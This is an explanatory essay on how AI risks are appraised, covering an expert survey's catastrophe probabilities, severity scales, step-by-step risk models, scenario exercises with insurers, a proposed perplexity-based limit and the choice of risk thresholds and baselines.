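| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe | 95% confidence interval |
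|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities, such as deception and weapons design, that could cause harm through misuse or accident. "Competitive dynamics" means a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems.

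The last column shows how precisely the survey measured the average, not the range of expert opinion. Suppose 50 experts put the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent and another 50 put it at 41 per cent. The average is 21 per cent and the confidence interval is about 17 to 25 per cent, although no expert gave an answer close to that range.

The width of the interval gives a rough idea of how much the real experts disagreed. Of the 272, 120 claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities. If all of them rated that risk, the standard deviation, a measure of how far answers typically lie from the average, was about:

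(26.4 − 16.9) ÷ 2 ÷ 1.96 × √120 ≈ 27 percentage points

The figure would be lower if fewer of them answered. But a spread of 27 points around an average of 21.5 would mean that many experts gave very low probabilities and some gave very high ones, because nobody can answer below zero. Saeri and colleagues describe this disagreement in words, reporting that most experts expected "substantial" harm but differed sharply over the chance of catastrophe.

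Experts also rated only the subjects they knew, so each risk had its own panel. As many as 163 people could rate the lack of transparency in AI systems, compared with only 34 for environmental harm. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who specialise in a danger may worry about it more than others do. Part of the ranking may therefore reflect who chose which field. The experts thought AI users and the general public were the most vulnerable to these risks, but only people with professional or research experience of AI risk could take part in the survey.

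### One scale for every harm

Saeri and colleagues compared 24 risks on a scale that covered ten kinds of harm, including physical injury, financial loss, and damage to privacy and democracy. They counted a risk as catastrophic if it caused more than 1 million deaths, a financial loss of at least $100 billion, a "global democratic collapse" or something similarly grave.

Placing these harms on the same level involves a value judgement. If $100 billion is as bad as 1 million deaths, each death is equivalent to $100,000. American regulators commonly use a figure above $10 million, which would make a million deaths as bad as a loss of more than $10 trillion. The comparison is rough because both thresholds are minimums for an open-ended category. But someone who cares mainly about deaths could accept every forecast in the survey and still reject the ranking.

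Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. They first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it because some risks already cause more damage than that each year. They also warn that small changes to the scale could move some risks across the 10 per cent line.

The experts' comments show that they used the top category for very different harms. One, writing about false information, treated losses of $20 billion a year as catastrophic, presumably because they would total $100 billion over five years. Another, writing about AI systems with their own goals, imagined a virus escaping from a laboratory and killing everyone.

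As with p(doom), the meaning of the number depends on the definition of catastrophe. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An earlier forecasting tournament set it at 800 million deaths, and its participants gave probabilities of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030. Part of the large gap between these probabilities and the survey's 21.5 per cent comes from different definitions of catastrophe, but a minister comparing the figures might attribute all of it to disagreement about AI.

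The scale did not work for AI welfare, the possibility that AI systems themselves could be harmed. None of the ten kinds of harm covered this, so experts were told to adapt the column for human and civil rights, which many could not do. One expert thought AI suffering was extremely unlikely but could be far worse than all factory farming if it happened. Another was more worried that people would make bad decisions because they wrongly believed AI could suffer.

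Saeri and colleagues left AI welfare out of their main figures and warned readers not to take its low ratings as evidence that it was unimportant. That was better than printing a number nobody could interpret. But the headline claim that all 24 risks have more than a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe still includes AI welfare.

### Words and numbers

More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which over 30 countries and international organisations support. The contributors describe the evidence and its gaps, and leave the choice of policy to governments. They report that some experts consider loss of control implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention because the harm could be so severe. This advice is plural, but to make it conditional as well, advisers need to state which beliefs about future AI systems lead to each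 view.

"Likely enough" could mean 1 per cent to one reader and 20 per cent to another. Jackson and colleagues make a similar complaint about AI companies' safety policies, which often promise to act if a model gives "meaningful uplift" to someone building a biological weapon. Two officials could agree to that phrase while one means a 5 per cent increase in successful attacks and the other means a doubling. If each had to write down a number, they would discover the disagreement before they had to act on the policy.

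People can also check numbers against events. The survey's averages imply that, with no new safeguards, the expected number of risks that reach the catastrophic level by September 2030 is at least:

18 × 0.10 + 6 × 0.05 = 2.1

This sum holds even if the catastrophes are linked, although links make it more likely that none will happen or that several will happen together. One disaster could also count under several headings. A count of zero in 2030 would therefore be weak evidence against the experts' estimates. A report that called these risks "serious" without giving numbers could not be checked against a count.

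This advantage is greatest for deaths and money. The scale also lists an "inability to discern facts" across society as a sign of catastrophe, but people in 2030 may well disagree about whether that has happened.

### Modelling the path to harm

Risk modellers go further than the survey and break a danger into steps. Nuclear engineers have done this since the 1970s by estimating how likely each part of a reactor is to fail and combining the results. Researchers are now adapting the approach to AI, mainly to assess the risks of cyberattacks and weapons.

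A simple model of cybercrime might start with 1,000 attempted attacks a year. An attacker has to get into a network (50 per cent succeed), gain control of it (20 per cent of those) and avoid detection long enough to do damage (10 per cent of those). A successful attack costs $5 million. The expected damage is:

1,000 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × $5 million = $50 million a year

If AI doubles the success rate of the second step to 40 per cent, the damage rises to $100 million. A critic who doubts the 40 per cent estimate can replace it and keep the rest of the calculation, which is much harder to do with an expert's overall impression.

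The model also assumes, less visibly, that success at one step is unrelated to success at the next. Suppose an attacker has to write harmful software and then hide it, with a 10 per cent chance of managing each. The chance of doing both is 1 per cent if the two are independent, but 10 per cent if the same skill decides both. Jackson and colleagues say that most current models assume independence, although an AI system that is good at one of these tasks is likely to be good at the other. Modelling the links is laborious because the number of possible pairs grows quickly, from 10 for five quantities to 45 for ten.

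The experts at the workshop suspected that many models underestimate the total danger, because they cover only a few of the ways AI could cause harm. A low estimate may still help a company decide which safeguard to buy first, but it is a poor basis for declaring a system safe. Unlike flood forecasters, modellers cannot check their results against past catastrophes, but they can test individual steps, for instance by measuring how much an AI system helps novice hackers. Some use AI systems to simulate expert opinions, which costs little but is circular when assessing AI.

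Jackson and colleagues recommend using several models with different assumptions. If the models agree, people can be more confident in the result, and if they disagree, the modellers can find out which assumption matters most. Suppose one model puts the yearly damage at $10 million and another at $1 billion, but both show that better passwords would prevent more of it than staff training. A company could then prioritise better passwords without knowing which estimate was right.

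This is close to the plural and conditional advice that Stirling recommends. But Jackson and colleagues also suggest averaging the models, as weather forecasters do. Forecasters can weight each model by its record because they learn every day whether it rained, but modellers of AI catastrophes have no such record. A minister who received only the average would therefore miss the most useful information, which is how the models differ.

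The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls on developers of the most advanced models to carry out "state of the art" risk modelling. Jackson and colleagues say that the Code does not define the phrase and that experts have not agreed on what it means. A company could therefore say it had followed the Code whether it submitted a single estimate or five rival models.

Publishing a detailed model of a biological attack could help an attacker, a problem that open publication did not raise for dams or electricity. The workshop's participants favoured publishing general findings and giving the sensitive details only to trusted bodies. Outsiders could then see that two models disagreed about an attack, but might have to trust someone else's account of why.

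### Catastrophes that nobody has observed

A risk model can include only the dangers its makers have thought of. Carpenter and colleagues call this problem "deep ambiguity", which corresponds to ignorance in Stirling's terms. They propose to reduce it by using two groups. One would write detailed stories of possible catastrophes, and the other, made up of insurance underwriters, would estimate how likely each catastrophe is and what it would cost. The groups would repeat the exercise regularly, and decision-makers would receive summary figures.

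The idea comes from an American terrorism insurance programme. The government asked insurers to imagine a car bomb exploding at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 o'clock on a Tuesday morning and spreading radioactive caesium over part of the city. The insurers had to estimate property damage, lost business and injured workers' claims. No such attack had happened, but the details gave them a basis for calculating the losses.

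To see how this could change an estimate, suppose AI has caused two accidents a year, costing $10 million each. An analyst who relies on the record expects losses of $20 million a year. The writers then invent an attack that would cost $50 billion, and the underwriters give it a chance of 1 in 500 each year:

$50 billion ÷ 500 = $100 million a year

The expected loss is now $120 million, six times the original figure. But if another underwriter puts the chance at 1 in 5,000, the expected loss is only $30 million. A decision-maker who sees just one of these figures will not know how heavily it depends on a single guess, so the summary should include both.

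Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and underwriters to work independently, and argue that the process could calm exaggerated fears as well as reveal neglected dangers. An underwriter who has to work through each step of a story may notice that one is nearly impossible.

Writing a story about an event moves it only from ignorance to uncertainty. Events that nobody imagines still count as zero in the total. Underwriters also know much more about pricing damage to a building than the loss of a free press, so their figures could understate the second kind of harm.

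### A limit based on perplexity

Perplexity is much simpler to measure. Late in 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using it as the shared measure for industry-wide limits, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. A week later, Sam Altman and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman called on AI companies to agree on how far AI may surpass people and to put safeguards in place before each step up, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

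Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The tester shows the model a passage one word at a time and records the probability it gave to each word that actually came next. For n words with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the formula is:

perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/pₙ)^(1/n)

If a model gives two words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity is √(2 × 8) = 4, the same as if each word had been one of four equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit would forbid companies to go below a certain perplexity until they had shown that their safeguards were adequate.

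A company could get round such a limit by stopping just short of it and then training its model intensively on hacking through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. The model could become far more dangerous while its perplexity hardly changed.

This is a strong objection to using perplexity alone. A simple limit still has advantages, but it belongs to the commitment stage, when governments or companies have decided what it is for and someone has to set a threshold. A speed limit is a crude measure of dangerous driving, but drivers understand it and the police can enforce it.

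An appraisal should explain why it draws the line where it does. OpenAI says it wants to keep people in control of the future, but people disagree about what that means. A perplexity score can't measure whether people are still in control if their government always follows AI advice. OpenAI also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", which other participants in an appraisal might dispute.

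### How much risk is acceptable

Older industries usually state their limits as probabilities of harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. American aviation rules allow at most one failure per billion flight hours of the kind that would prevent safe flight and landing. British nuclear regulators consider a yearly risk of death per plant unacceptable if it is above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable if it is below 1 in a million.

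AI companies mostly define their limits by capability rather than harm. They promise extra safeguards once a model can do certain dangerous things, such as help with a cyberattack. Capability is easier to test than harm, but the same model is more dangerous when there are many attackers and defences are weak. Perplexity is even less directly related to harm, because it is an indirect measure of capability.

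The choice of threshold can determine the result even when everyone accepts the probabilities. The table uses the survey's averages for the scenario with safeguards.

| Highest acceptable chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Risks that exceed it |
|---|---|
| 5% | All 24 |
| 10% | 5 |
| 15% | None |

Saeri and colleagues used 10 per cent only as a reference level for comparing the risks, but they say that many safety frameworks would call a risk that high intolerable, and they conclude that governments should act urgently. That is reasonable on their figures, since a 12 per cent chance over five years is about 2.5 per cent a year, some 250 times the British limit for a nuclear plant. The comparison is unfair in that it compares a single plant with all the AI in the world. A limit as strict as the nuclear one would also reject all 24 risks, so it could not help a minister choose which to deal with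 first.

Hiring software has the same problem on a smaller scale. Under a traditional American rule, a selection process is suspect if any group's success rate is less than 80 per cent of the most successful group's. A program that selects 20 per cent of men and 15 per cent of women has a ratio of 0.75, so it fails, but it would pass if the cut-off were 0.7. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, note that no evidence shows 0.8 to be a better cut-off than 0.7 or 0.9.

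They also found that three-quarters of the results they reviewed had no estimate of variability. A program with an average ratio of 0.85 may be safely above the cut-off if its results are steady, but may often fall below it if they vary widely. Publishing only "pass" hides which cut-off was chosen and how likely the program is to fall below it.

### Risk compared with what

Many AI companies judge a new model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to some baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies use different baselines, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's previous model and competitors' models.

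Suppose criminals will carry out 20 serious attacks a year if a company releases its new model, and the company's rule is to release a model only if it adds less than 15 per cent to the risk.

| Baseline | Attacks a year without the new model | Increase | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A world without AI | 10 | 100% | Withhold |
| The company's previous model | 18 | 11% | Release |
| A rival's model, already on sale | 20 | 0% | Release |

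The company can make a good case for the last baseline, because withholding a model protects nobody if criminals can already use an equally capable one. But if every company reasons this way, the total risk can keep rising without any release breaking the rule. Seven releases that each add 10 per cent would almost double it (1.1⁷ ≈ 1.95). Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" problem. A government responsible for the whole industry needs to know the total risk as well as what each release would change, which is what the company needs to know about its own.

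The survey's experts ran into the same difficulty. One asked whether they should report all the harm that AI does or only the difference from a world without it. The expert gave the example of a formula that overestimates kidney function in some patients, who then miss out on transplants. A more accurate blood test exists, but the patients' insurance might not pay for it. Someone who compares the formula with the blood test will blame the formula for the resulting deaths, while someone who thinks these patients would otherwise get no test may not.

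### A plural version of the survey

Multicriteria mapping could show how such choices affect decisions about AI. Participants might use their own criteria and baselines to compare releasing a model, delaying it and restricting who can use it. Ziosi and colleagues mention multi-criteria analysis among the methods that could help with these decisions, but say that the methods' suitability for advanced AI remains largely untested. The Delphi survey cannot replace this kind of mapping, because its experts rated dangers and did not compare policies.

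Saeri and colleagues could still put much of their published work into a plural and conditional form. The first page might look like this.

| What the reader wants to know | Leading risks |
|---|---|
| Which risks do the most harm on average if nobody adds safeguards? | Dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, false information |
| Which of those five are most likely to be catastrophic? | Dangerous capabilities (21.5%), weapons and cyberattacks (21.0%), power centralisation (18.0%) |
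| Which risks are most likely to be catastrophic even with safeguards? | Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm (12% each), inequality and unemployment, power centralisation (11% each) |
| Which risks did experts most often put among their top three concerns? | Weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities (21.6% each) |

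Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and power centralisation appear in every row, so a minister could make them priorities without first deciding which question matters most. The case for prioritising the other risks is conditional. Safeguards reduce the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics from about 17 to 7 per cent, so competitive dynamics are most urgent for a minister who expects companies and governments to do little. Environmental harm appears only in the third row, and at most 34 experts rated it. False information matters more to someone worried about widespread moderate harm than to someone worried mainly about catastrophe.

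For each risk, the second page would show the share of experts who put the chance of catastrophe below 1 per cent, between 1 and 10 per cent, between 10 and 50 per cent, and above 50 per cent, with the main reason each group gave. It would also describe what each group meant by safeguards, as far as their comments reveal it, because the survey left experts to imagine their own. Saeri and colleagues have made their data public, so other researchers could produce this page too.

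Some of the conditions would need a new survey. Experts gave each risk one rating covering all ten kinds of harm, so nobody can use the ratings to rank the risks by deaths alone. A new survey could ask about deaths, money and political freedom separately and let readers apply their own weights. It could also split AI welfare into two questions, one about harm to AI systems and one about harm to people who are mistaken about them.

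Saeri and colleagues have already made one distinction that ministers would find useful. They think disagreements about who is vulnerable to AI are largely factual, and that better evidence could settle them, but that disagreements about who is responsible are largely about values. For example, more research could show how often criminals use rented computing power to run AI systems, but ministers would still have to decide whether the companies that rent it out should pay for the damage.
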